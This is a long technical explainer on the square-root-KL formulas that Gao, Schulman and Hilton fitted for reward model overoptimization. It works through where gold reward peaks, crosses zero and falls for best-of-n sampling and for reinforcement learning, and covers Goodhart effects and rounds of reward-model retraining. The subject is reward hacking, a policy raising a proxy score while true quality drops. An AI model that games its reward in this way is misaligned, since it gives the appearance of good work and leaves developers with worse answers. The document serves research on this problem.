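# Turning points and asymptotes of the square-root-KL formulas for gold reward

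## The two formulas and what their symbols mean

Reward model overoptimization is a decline in the true quality of a language model's answers when developers optimize the model too hard against an imperfect measure of quality. The measure is usually a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. At first, the answers improve as their scores rise. Later, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

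Two short formulas describe this rise and fall, one for each of two common ways of optimizing a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Each formula gives true quality as a function of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and each has two coefficients estimated from data. From these coefficients, a few lines of algebra give the point where quality peaks and the point where the optimized model is no better than the starting model.

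### Gold reward and proxy reward

Measuring the decline with human judges would take a very large number of judgments, because the effects are small and fitting a curve requires many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward. Optimization uses only the proxy reward, and the gold reward is used only to check the result.

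The policy is the language model being optimized. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. In most of the experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Before optimizing it, the researchers trained it on human-written answers, so the initial policy could already follow instructions to some degree.

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy generates n independent responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the network's parameters step by step so that responses with high proxy reward become more probable. For this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for language models. Developers who use PPO often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy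 moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero except in one group of experiments that studied the penalty, although PPO still limits how much the policy can change in each update.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the two rewards. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single sample, the 1.2-billion-parameter policy gave a rambling answer about mussels, with a proxy reward of −0.19 and a gold reward of −0.52. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of only −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold reward varies irregularly like this on a single prompt. It rises and falls smoothly only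 in averages over many prompts, which both formulas describe.

The gold reward is itself the output of a model. In a forum post titled *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Leo Gao noted that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The conference version of the paper with the same title (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) adds that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

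### Where zero lies

A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because its training depends only on the difference between two scores. The modeled probability that response A beats response B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Gao and colleagues could therefore choose the origin, and they shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average score is 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

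A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the policy's average gold score is one standard deviation of gold scores above the initial policy's. A gold reward of 0 means that, on average, the policy's answers are as good by the gold model's standard as those of the fine-tuned model it started from. A policy that climbs to 1.2 and then falls back to 0 has lost only what optimization gained. A negative value means that optimization made the policy's answers worse on average by the same standard.

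### Distance from the initial policy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial policy. For each response drawn from the optimized policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the logarithm of the ratio. KL is the average of this number over many responses and prompts. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Gao and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.

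OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which explains the same mathematics, includes a special case that helps with interpreting KL values. Suppose the optimized policy samples from the initial policy until a response falls in a chosen set, then returns that response. Its KL is −log p, where p is the chance that a single sample falls in the set. A KL of 1 nat corresponds to a set that the initial policy hits about 37% of the time, and 5.9 nats to a set that it hits about once in 370 samples.

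For best-of-n, KL follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has u below some value t only if all n samples do, which happens with probability tⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] is the average of log u for the winner and equals −1/n. Hence

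KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues use this expression throughout and cite Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for it. The derivation treats ties and repeated responses as negligible; in general the expression is an upper bound on KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The values that matter most for the best-of-n experiments are these, with d standing for the square root of KL:

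| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The number of samples needed rises steeply with d. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies the work by sixty and adds only 0.73 to d. For large n, the KL is nearly log n − 1, so a KL of 20 nats would take about e²¹, or 1.3 billion, samples per prompt.

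Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers must estimate KL from the policy's own samples. It also moves the policy much farther from its starting point. Each step begins with the policy the last step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps.

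### Why the square root

Both formulas use d because KL behaves like a squared distance when the change is small. For example, consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 under the initial policy, where heads earns a reward of 1. Raising the probability to 0.55 gives a KL of 0.0050 and increases the average reward by 0.05. Raising it to 0.60 doubles the reward gain to 0.10, but the KL becomes about four times as large, at 0.0201. Because d only doubles, from 0.071 to 0.142, reward plotted against d is close to a straight line near the start. Plotted against KL, it would be a curve with a vertical tangent at zero.

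Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) made this argument for language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They noticed that reward-model scores rose almost linearly with √KL during training. They reasoned that because the initial policy had not been optimized for reward, there was no reason to expect reward to be flat under small changes to it. The argument holds only for small changes, and it concerns the rise in reward. More recent theory supports the square root more broadly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model responses as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards and prove that the best attainable gain grows like √KL until the amount of comparison data limits it.

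The same value of d can represent different amounts of optimization in the two methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without raising either score, and reinforcement learning causes a good deal of this drift. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed that at the same average reward, a policy trained with PPO lies farther from its starting point than a best-of-n policy, although human judges rated the two about equally. In *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL in the curves of Gao and colleagues, which is a factor of about 3.2 in d.

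### The formulas

Write R(d) for the average gold reward at distance d. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the quadratic form

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning the logarithmic form

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Both formulas use the same two letters, with subscripts to tell them apart, but the letters mean different things in each. Dividing by d shows this, because R/d is the gold reward per unit of distance.

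In the quadratic form, the average gold reward per unit of distance is R/d = α − βd, which is a straight line in d. The coefficient α is the rate at which gold reward rises at d = 0, and β is the amount by which the average falls with each further unit of distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the average is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at d = 1, 2 and 3, and multiplying by d gives gold rewards of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2.

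In the logarithmic form, the return falls by 0.69β each time d doubles. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the return at d = 1, 2, 4 and 8 is 1.00, 0.72, 0.45 and 0.17. Because the logarithm of 1 is 0, α is the gold reward at d = 1, that is, at a KL of one nat. It is not a starting slope, because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks toward zero, making the curve vertical at the origin. This contradicts the straight-line start that motivated the use of d. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails there, but they kept it because the alternatives with a finite starting slope fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.

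These coefficients are illustrative, because Gao and colleagues published their fitted values only as points on a chart, plotted against the size of the proxy reward model. Both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size, and β gets smaller as the proxy gets larger. In reinforcement learning, α is the same for every proxy size and only β varies.

The researchers found both formulas by trying out expressions on their measured curves, not by deriving them from a theory. In the forum post, Gao wrote only that they suspect "deeper theoretical reasons" behind them. The evidence is stronger for the quadratic form. The team settled on it when their best-of-n data reached n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve correctly predicted the new points. They chose the logarithmic form after seeing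 all the reinforcement learning data, then checked it less rigorously by refitting α and β to the low-KL part of the data and comparing the resulting curve with the rest.

Even the longer best-of-n experiment stops at d = 3.16, but the formulas can be evaluated at any distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the quadratic form gives a gold reward of −10 at d = 10, ten standard deviations below the initial policy. No experiment supports that value, and best-of-n could reach that distance only by drawing more than 10⁴³ responses to each prompt. The same two coefficients determine the peak, the zero crossing and the fall beyond it, so for each feature one has to check whether the measurements reached that far or whether it follows only from the choice of formula.

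## Best-of-n: where the quadratic curve peaks, crosses zero and how it falls

The quadratic form is R(d) = αd − βd². When α and β are both positive, its graph is a parabola that starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Examples throughout use the illustrative coefficients α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

### The peak and the zero crossing

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It starts at α and shrinks steadily as d grows. The curve peaks where the slope reaches zero, at

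d* = α/(2β).

Putting this distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R* = α · α/(2β) − β · α²/(4β²) = α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β).

For the zero crossing, the factored form d(α − βd) is more convenient. It equals zero at d = 0, which is the initial policy, and again where βd = α, at

d0 = α/β = 2d*.

The zero crossing is at twice the d of the peak, and KL is the square of d, so the crossing lies at four times the KL of the peak. The coefficients cancel, so this factor is the same for every proxy and every policy. In the example, d* = 2 and d0 = 4, so gold reward peaks at 0.8 at a KL of 4 nats and returns to the initial policy's level at 16 nats.

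Completing the square gives the same curve as R = R* − β(d − d*)². Since R* = βd*², dividing by R* leaves a version with no coefficients at all:

R/R* = 1 − (d/d* − 1)².

At 1.5 times the peak distance, the policy's gain in gold reward is 75% of its maximum. At twice the peak distance the gain is zero, and at three times the peak distance the policy scores below the initial policy by three times the maximum gain.

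The factor of four between the KL at the peak and the KL at the zero crossing follows from the quadratic form and is not a finding about language models. The peak's height R* and location d* fix both coefficients, through α = 2R*/d* and β = R*/d*², and therefore the rest of the curve. A fit to data that end soon after the peak will still put the zero crossing at four times the peak's KL, whatever the policy would actually do there.

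The peak and the zero crossing depend only on the ratio of α to β, so shrinking both coefficients by the same factor flattens the curve without moving either point. Gao and colleagues observed something close to this when they compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

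Changing β alone affects the peak's location much more than its height. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the height to 1.6 but quadruples the KL at the peak from 4 nats to 16, where the old curve crossed zero.

### What the initial slope measures

Best-of-n experiments cannot measure the initial slope α directly, because the smallest step away from d = 0, from n = 1 to n = 2, already gives d = 0.44. The average slope over this step is α − 0.44β, or 0.71 in the example, so estimating α requires a slight extrapolation back to d = 0.

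α has an upper limit if gold rewards follow a normal distribution. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, no policy at a KL of K can raise average gold reward by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. Their proof starts from the fact that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this expression and gives the bound. With σ = 1, the bound is 1.41d, so α cannot exceed 1.41.

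Even a perfect proxy falls a little short of this with best-of-n. The higher of two draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.56, which is 1.28 per unit of d.

An imperfect proxy lowers α further. Gao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward then selects partly for high gold reward and partly for high noise. If gold reward and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero, a response's expected gold reward is its proxy reward times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, expected gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward.

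This kind of loss, which they call regressional Goodhart, makes the gold curve rise more slowly than the proxy curve but never makes it turn down. They therefore take the proxy score's slope minus α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. This is approximate because it assumes that proxy reward is linear in d, whereas the proxy curve in their best-of-n data bends slightly and a straight line fitted it poorly.

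The downturn has to come from β. The 2022 version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes it mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In its example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### A caption with the wrong expression

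One chart in the paper's appendix shows the highest gold reward that the quadratic form predicts for best-of-n. The caption gives this maximum as α/(2β), both in the 2022 version and in the conference version that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. The maximum is actually α²/(4β), and α/(2β) is d*, the location of the peak.

In the example, the caption's expression equals 2, but the true height is 0.8. The expression also has the wrong units. α is a reward per unit of distance and β is a reward per unit of distance squared, so α/β is a distance, not a reward.

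The two quantities differ by a factor of α/2, so they would agree only if α were 2, well above the ceiling of 1.41 in the normal model. The mistake may be only in the caption, and the chart itself may show the correct heights. Either way, readers can compute the peak heights from the plotted coefficients as α²/(4β).

### The fall per nat

Gao and colleagues plot their curves against KL on an axis with a square-root scale, which makes the best-of-n curves look like parabolas. On an ordinary KL axis the shape is different. Substituting d = √KL gives

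R = α√KL − β · KL.

The first term grows ever more slowly, while the second takes away a fixed amount per nat. The slope with respect to KL is

α/(2√KL) − β = −β(1 − d*/d).

The slope of gold reward with respect to KL is zero at the peak and −β/2 at the zero crossing. At ten times the peak distance, or a hundred times the peak's KL, it is −0.9β. The slope approaches −β as KL grows, so β is the limiting loss of gold reward per nat.

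The curve has no straight-line asymptote, even though its slope approaches the constant −β. For a line c − β · KL to be an asymptote, R + β · KL would have to approach c, but that sum equals α√KL, which grows without limit. In the example, the curve lies 3.2 above the line −0.2 · KL at the zero crossing, 8 above it at 100 nats (−12 compared with −20) and 80 above it at 10,000 nats. The gap keeps widening, although it becomes small relative to the total loss.

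Measured against d, the fall has no limiting rate. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches −α at the zero crossing, the negative of its initial value, and continues to steepen linearly with d. The formula has no lower bound on either axis. The 2022 paper accordingly describes β as leading to "an unbounded loss of utility", a passage absent from the conference version, though whether gold reward could really fall forever is a separate question.

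### The fall per sample

A person running best-of-n chooses n, not KL. With the large-n approximation KL ≈ log n − 1, the curve becomes

R ≈ α√(log n − 1) − β(log n − 1).

For large n, the leading term is −β log n. Multiplying n by ten adds about 2.3 nats of KL, which can lower gold reward by at most 2.3β, or 0.46 in the example. The actual loss is smaller at every n tried so far, because the square-root term is still growing. In the example, going from 60,000 to 600,000 samples lowers gold reward by only 0.18.

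KL grows slowly with n, which OpenAI names as the main limitation of best-of-n. For the same reason, overshooting the peak lowers gold reward only slightly. The table shows the example from two samples to a trillion.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward R | Slope per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
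| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 trillion | 26.63 | 5.16 | −1.20 | −0.12 |

Ten samples give more than four-fifths of the maximum gain in gold reward, and any n from 30 to about 1,080 gives a gold reward within 5% of the peak. Raising n about 400-fold from its value at the peak, to 60,000, loses a third of the gain, and raising it another 400-fold loses the rest.

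Because the curve is flat near its peak, the best n is also very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak height only from 0.80 to 0.89 but moves the peak from 147 samples to about 380. Halving β to 0.10 moves the peak to 24 million samples.

The peak can also be located without assuming a parabola. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold and derive a condition for it from the ranking of responses by proxy reward. Let u again be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given one, and let r(u) be the average gold reward at that rank. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average gold reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

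∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which for large n means roughly the top 1/n of responses. Increasing n slightly makes these responses more likely to win and all the others less likely. Gold reward stops rising when these responses are, on average, no better than the others. In the example, which peaks at n = 147, these are the top 0.7% by proxy reward.

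Khalaf and colleagues solve the condition numerically, which requires both proxy and gold scores for a sample of responses. Aouad and colleagues more simply measure gold reward at a series of values of n up to 8,192 and take the highest. Both methods work without α or β, but neither can locate a zero crossing beyond the samples.

### How many samples a zero crossing takes

The longest best-of-n run used 60,000 samples and ended at 10.0 nats. The curve crosses zero at four times the KL of its peak, so the crossing can fall within that range only if the peak comes at 2.5 nats (n = 32) or less. A run that stops at 1,000 samples, or 5.9 nats, can include the crossing only if the peak comes by n = 10.

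If the quadratic form is right, a curve that peaks at a hundred samples or more will still be above zero at 60,000. Finding no zero crossing in that range therefore rules out only an early one, and does not indicate that gold reward would level off.

A simple rule converts the peak's sample count, n*, into the sample count at the zero crossing, n0. For large n, the factor of four between the two KL values becomes

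log n0 − 1 ≈ 4(log n* − 1).

Hence log n0 ≈ 4 log n* − 3, or

n0 ≈ n*⁴/e³,

where e³ is about 20. The approximation drops the 1/n term from the exact KL expression, which makes the result too low by a factor of about e^(4/n*). The error is large for a peak at ten samples and negligible for one at a thousand.

| Peak at n* | KL at peak | KL at zero crossing | n0 from the exact expression | n0 from the rule |
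|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 5.61 | 742 | 498 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 9.99 | 59,200 | 52,200 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 14.46 | 5.18 million | 4.98 million |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 23.64 | 50.0 billion | 49.8 billion |

The number of samples at the zero crossing grows roughly as the fourth power of the number at the peak, so moving the peak from 100 samples to 1,000 multiplies the samples needed for the crossing by nearly ten thousand. For most peaks, the crossing requires too many samples to observe in practice by best-of-n sampling.

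These sample counts rely on the expression log n − (n − 1)/n, which is an upper bound on the true KL. Gao and colleagues computed d from the same expression when they fitted α and β, so converting a point on their curve back into n introduces no new error, though the true KL at that n may be lower than the stated value. If the coefficients were instead fitted to measured KL, the sample counts are minimums, and reaching a true KL of 16 nats would take at least 24 million samples per prompt.

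On some prompts, no number of samples would be enough, because the KL has an upper limit. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the single response with the highest proxy reward. If the initial policy gives that response with probability 1 in 1,000, the KL for that prompt can never exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The expression log n − (n − 1)/n passes that value at about 2,700 samples and keeps growing.

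Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the initial policy's most likely response. At n = 147, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no response is more likely than about 2 in 10 million. At 24 million samples, the same guarantee requires every response to have a probability below about 10⁻¹⁷. Prompts with long, varied answers can meet such a condition, but those with short factual answers cannot. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the expression was already well above the true KL at around 20 samples.

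## Reinforcement learning: where the logarithmic curve peaks, crosses zero and how it falls

Reinforcement learning can take a policy hundreds of nats from its starting point, so it can reach parts of the curve that best-of-n sampling never reaches. The logarithmic form is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where α and β are positive. The worked examples again use illustrative values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

### The peak and the zero crossing

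By the product rule, the slope of the curve is

R′(d) = α − β − β log d.

It decreases as d grows and reaches zero where log d = α/β − 1. The peak therefore lies at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At this distance the bracket α − β log d equals β, which gives the height:

R* = βd*.

Gold reward returns to zero where the bracket itself is zero, at log d = α/β:

d0 = exp(α/β) = e·d*.

The curve crosses zero at e ≈ 2.72 times the distance of the peak, or e² ≈ 7.39 times its KL. In the example, α/β = 3, so the peak is at d* = e² ≈ 7.39, a KL of 54.6 nats, with a gold reward of 1.48. The curve crosses zero at d0 = e³ ≈ 20.1, a KL of 403 nats.

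The factor of 7.39 between the KL distances of the peak and the zero crossing comes from the formula, as does the factor of four in the quadratic form. The peak's position and height fix both coefficients, through β = R*/d* and α = β(1 + log d*), and therefore the curve beyond the peak. If a run following the example curve stopped at 100 nats, its last gold reward would be 1.39, only 6% below the maximum, yet the fit would place a zero crossing at 403 nats. The distances of the peak and the zero crossing both depend exponentially on α/β, so a small error in that ratio shifts both substantially.

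Dividing by R* and writing x for d/d* leaves a curve without coefficients:

R/R* = x(1 − log x).

At 1.5 times the peak distance, the policy keeps 89% of its maximum gain, and at twice the peak distance it keeps 61%. At four times the peak distance, its score is lower than the initial policy's by about 1.5 times the maximum gain.

### What α measures

In the logarithmic form, α is the gold reward at a KL of one nat (0.6 in the example), not the starting slope. The slope at that point is α − β, or 0.4. The slope equals α only at d = 1/e, which has no other special significance on the curve.

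A coefficient defined at a KL of 1 depends on the unit of KL. One bit is 0.693 nats, so if d_b is the square root of KL in bits, then d = 0.833·d_b. Substituting this into the formula gives

R = d_b [0.833(α + 0.183β) − 0.833β log d_b].

Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies β by 0.833. The new α depends on both the old α and the old β. In the example, α falls from 0.60 to 0.53, which is the gold reward at one bit. The peak stays at 54.6 nats, or 78.8 bits, and its height is still 1.48. In the quadratic form, the same change of units would multiply α by 0.833 and β by 0.693.

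Dividing KL by the length of the response has a larger effect. If every response had 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), one nat per token would be 100 nats per response, so the new α would be the gold reward at d = 10, which is 1.39. Values of α from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies measured KL in the same way.

For both formulas, Gao and colleagues measure regressional Goodhart, the loss to noise in the proxy, as the slope of the proxy curve minus α. This makes sense for best-of-n, where α is a slope, but in the logarithmic form the result depends on the unit used to measure KL.

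Suppose that proxy reward rises by 0.8 per unit of d. Subtracting α = 0.6 leaves 0.20. In bits, the proxy slope is 0.666 and α is 0.530, which leaves 0.136 per unit of d_b, or 0.163 per unit of d. The same training run would then have two different amounts of regressional Goodhart, because αd and −βd log d are not separate components of the curve. Changing the units moves reward between them.

Gao and colleagues' own measurements also conflict with the simple noise model. In that model, a response's expected gold reward depends only on its proxy reward, so two methods that select purely by proxy reward should reach the same gold reward at the same proxy reward. But they found that reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and later peaks at a higher gold reward.

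A reader commenting on the forum post by Gao and colleagues doubted more broadly that different Goodhart effects should separate so neatly into terms of a formula. The reply defended the separation for proxies that equal the gold reward plus well-behaved noise, but conceded that "the rest is a bit blurry". For reinforcement learning, it is safer to treat α simply as a measurement of the gold reward at one nat. Subtracting α from the proxy reward at one nat gives the shortfall in gold reward at that distance, whatever caused it.

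### One α for every proxy size

Because Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, their fitted curves for reinforcement learning all pass through the same point at d = 1. A policy one nat from its start has gained about the same gold reward whether its proxy has a few million parameters or a few billion, but the gains differ between proxies as the policy moves further away.

The table keeps α at 0.6 and lowers β, as a larger proxy does.

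| β | R at 0.25 nats | R at 1 nat | KL at peak | R* | KL at zero crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 16.4 | 1.01 | 122 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 54.6 | 1.48 | 403 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 403 | 3.01 | 2,981 |

Equal steps in β have increasingly large effects on the KL at the peak. The first step roughly doubles it, and the last multiplies it by more than seven. It is therefore risky to extend the measured trend, in which β falls roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, to much larger proxies.

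Below one nat of KL, the order of the curves reverses, and the smallest proxy gives the highest gold reward. Two curves with the same α differ by the difference in their β times −d log d, which changes sign at d = 1. The reversal is probably an artifact of the formula, because a less accurate proxy is unlikely to work better at the start of training, and Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail in this region.

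Whether α is constant also depends on the unit of KL. If the curves meet at one nat, they do not meet at one bit, so the same fits expressed in bits would have an α that changes with proxy size. The constant α is still informative because it shows where the curves meet, which is early in a run. In the example, one nat is 14% of the distance to the peak.

A constant α also ties the height of each peak to its location. Since β = α/(1 + log d*), the height is

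R* = αd*/(1 + log d*).

The peaks for different proxies should all lie on this one curve, and those farther out should be higher. A researcher could test this using only the measured peaks and a single estimate of α.

This result further complicates the noise interpretation. A larger proxy trained on the same comparisons generally predicts the gold labels better, so one would expect it to lose less to noise. But with α fixed, the gold term that is supposed to reflect this improvement does not change, so any improvement would have to appear in the slope of the proxy curve.

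### The fall by distance and by KL

For very large d, the term −βd log d dominates. It is a poor approximation at any distance a run is likely to reach, because log d grows so slowly that αd remains important. At 10,000 nats in the example, −βd log d is −92, while the curve is at −32. An exact expression is just as short:

R(d) = −βd log(d/d0).

The slope with respect to d is −β log(d/d*), where d* is the peak distance. It equals −β at the zero crossing and about −2.3β at ten times the peak distance. The slope steepens without limit, though only logarithmically, so the curve has neither a floor nor a straight-line asymptote.

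On a KL axis the shape is different. Dividing the slope by 2d, the rate at which KL grows with d, gives the change in gold reward per nat:

dR/dKL = −β log(d/d*)/(2d).

The function log(x)/x has its maximum at x = e, so the reward falls fastest per nat at d = e·d*. This is also the zero crossing, where the slope is −β/(2d0). Beyond that point, the curve flattens towards a slope of zero.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward R | Slope per unit of d | Slope per nat |
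|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2000 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.0268 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 | −0.13 | −0.0046 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | −2.87 | −0.29 | −0.0046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −32.1 | −0.52 | −0.0026 |

On a chart with an ordinary KL axis, gold reward can therefore appear to level off after the crossing even if it follows the logarithmic form exactly, so a flattening curve on this axis is not evidence of a floor. In the example, the loss per nat at 10,000 nats is about half of what it was at the crossing, but the total loss has reached 32 standard deviations and is still growing.

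Data that end soon after the peak may not settle which tail is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to results from methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The logarithmic form fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL but about the same error as a quadratic in d. The logarithmic form and the quadratic in d imply very different losses far from the initial policy.

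### The fall per training step

Developers choose how many steps to train, and KL follows from that choice. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly as the square of the number of steps t, so d = ct for some constant c, and

R = ct(α − β log c − β log t).

This is the logarithmic form again, with distance measured in steps t. At large t, it falls as −cβt log t. The constant c depends on the learning rate and other settings, but it cancels from the ratio of the zero-crossing step to the peak step. Gold reward returns to zero after 2.72 times as many steps as it took to peak. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would cross zero at about step 2,700, and by step 4,000 its gold reward would be below the initial policy's by about 1.5 times the maximum gain.

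The conversion fails if a KL penalty is strong enough to affect training. In the experiments with a penalty, KL eventually stopped growing and gold reward levelled off too. The policies followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as those trained without a penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

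The table compares the leading terms of the two tails. The coefficients come from separate fits, so β has a different value in each column.

| Measured against | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d | −βd² | −βd log d |
| KL | −β·KL | −(β/2)√KL log KL |
| Samples n or steps t | −β log n | −cβt log t |

Best-of-n eventually falls faster than reinforcement learning as distance or KL increases, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning is slower at both optimization and overoptimization for a given KL. But reinforcement learning falls faster when best-of-n is measured by samples and reinforcement learning by steps. Quadrupling the number of samples from the peak of the earlier best-of-n example, from 147 to 588, loses about 3% of the maximum gain, while quadrupling the number of steps from the peak in reinforcement learning loses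 about 250% of it.

The last row shows the effect of overshooting by a given factor. It does not compare the methods at equal amounts of work, because a sample and a training step take different amounts. A developer who draws far too many samples loses little, but one who trains several times too long can end up with a policy worse than the original.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

One common remedy is to stop partway, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used the logarithmic form to predict what k such rounds would achieve. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add, so that k rounds of length d/k bring the policy to distance d. The gains in gold reward must add up as well. Each round then contributes

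R(d/k) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k),

and k rounds together give

R_k(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward from a single round to the same distance d. In the example, at d = 7.39, gold reward is 1.48 with one round and 3.53 with four.

The formula can also be written R_k(d) = k·R(d/k), which is the one-round curve scaled up by a factor of k in both directions. The peak is k times as high, and both the peak and the zero crossing occur at k times the distance, or k² times the KL. In the example, four rounds would peak at 874 nats with a gold reward of 5.91.

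Taken literally, the formula implies that gold reward at any fixed distance grows without limit as the number of rounds k increases, because log k has no upper bound. Each round would get shorter and use only the steep beginning of the curve. Gao and colleagues expect this prediction to hold only up to some maximum k, and they expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round. They leave finding that minimum to future work.

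They also conclude that retraining does not affect the regressional Goodhart in α, and Gao and colleagues predict in their forum post that it will reduce only extremal Goodhart. Yet R_k has the same logarithmic form with α + β log k in place of α. Fitting the usual formula to a four-round run would give the same β as before but an α of 0.88 instead of 0.60. Retraining may well leave noise in the proxy unchanged, but α cannot be used to establish that, because retraining changes α in this derivation.

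The assumption about distance is based on how KL grows within a single run, but a new reward model could push the policy in a new direction. When small movements are at right angles, their KLs add rather than the square roots of their KLs, so four equal rounds would double the distance instead of quadrupling it. The predicted peak would come earlier but be just as high, because its height depends on the gains adding up.

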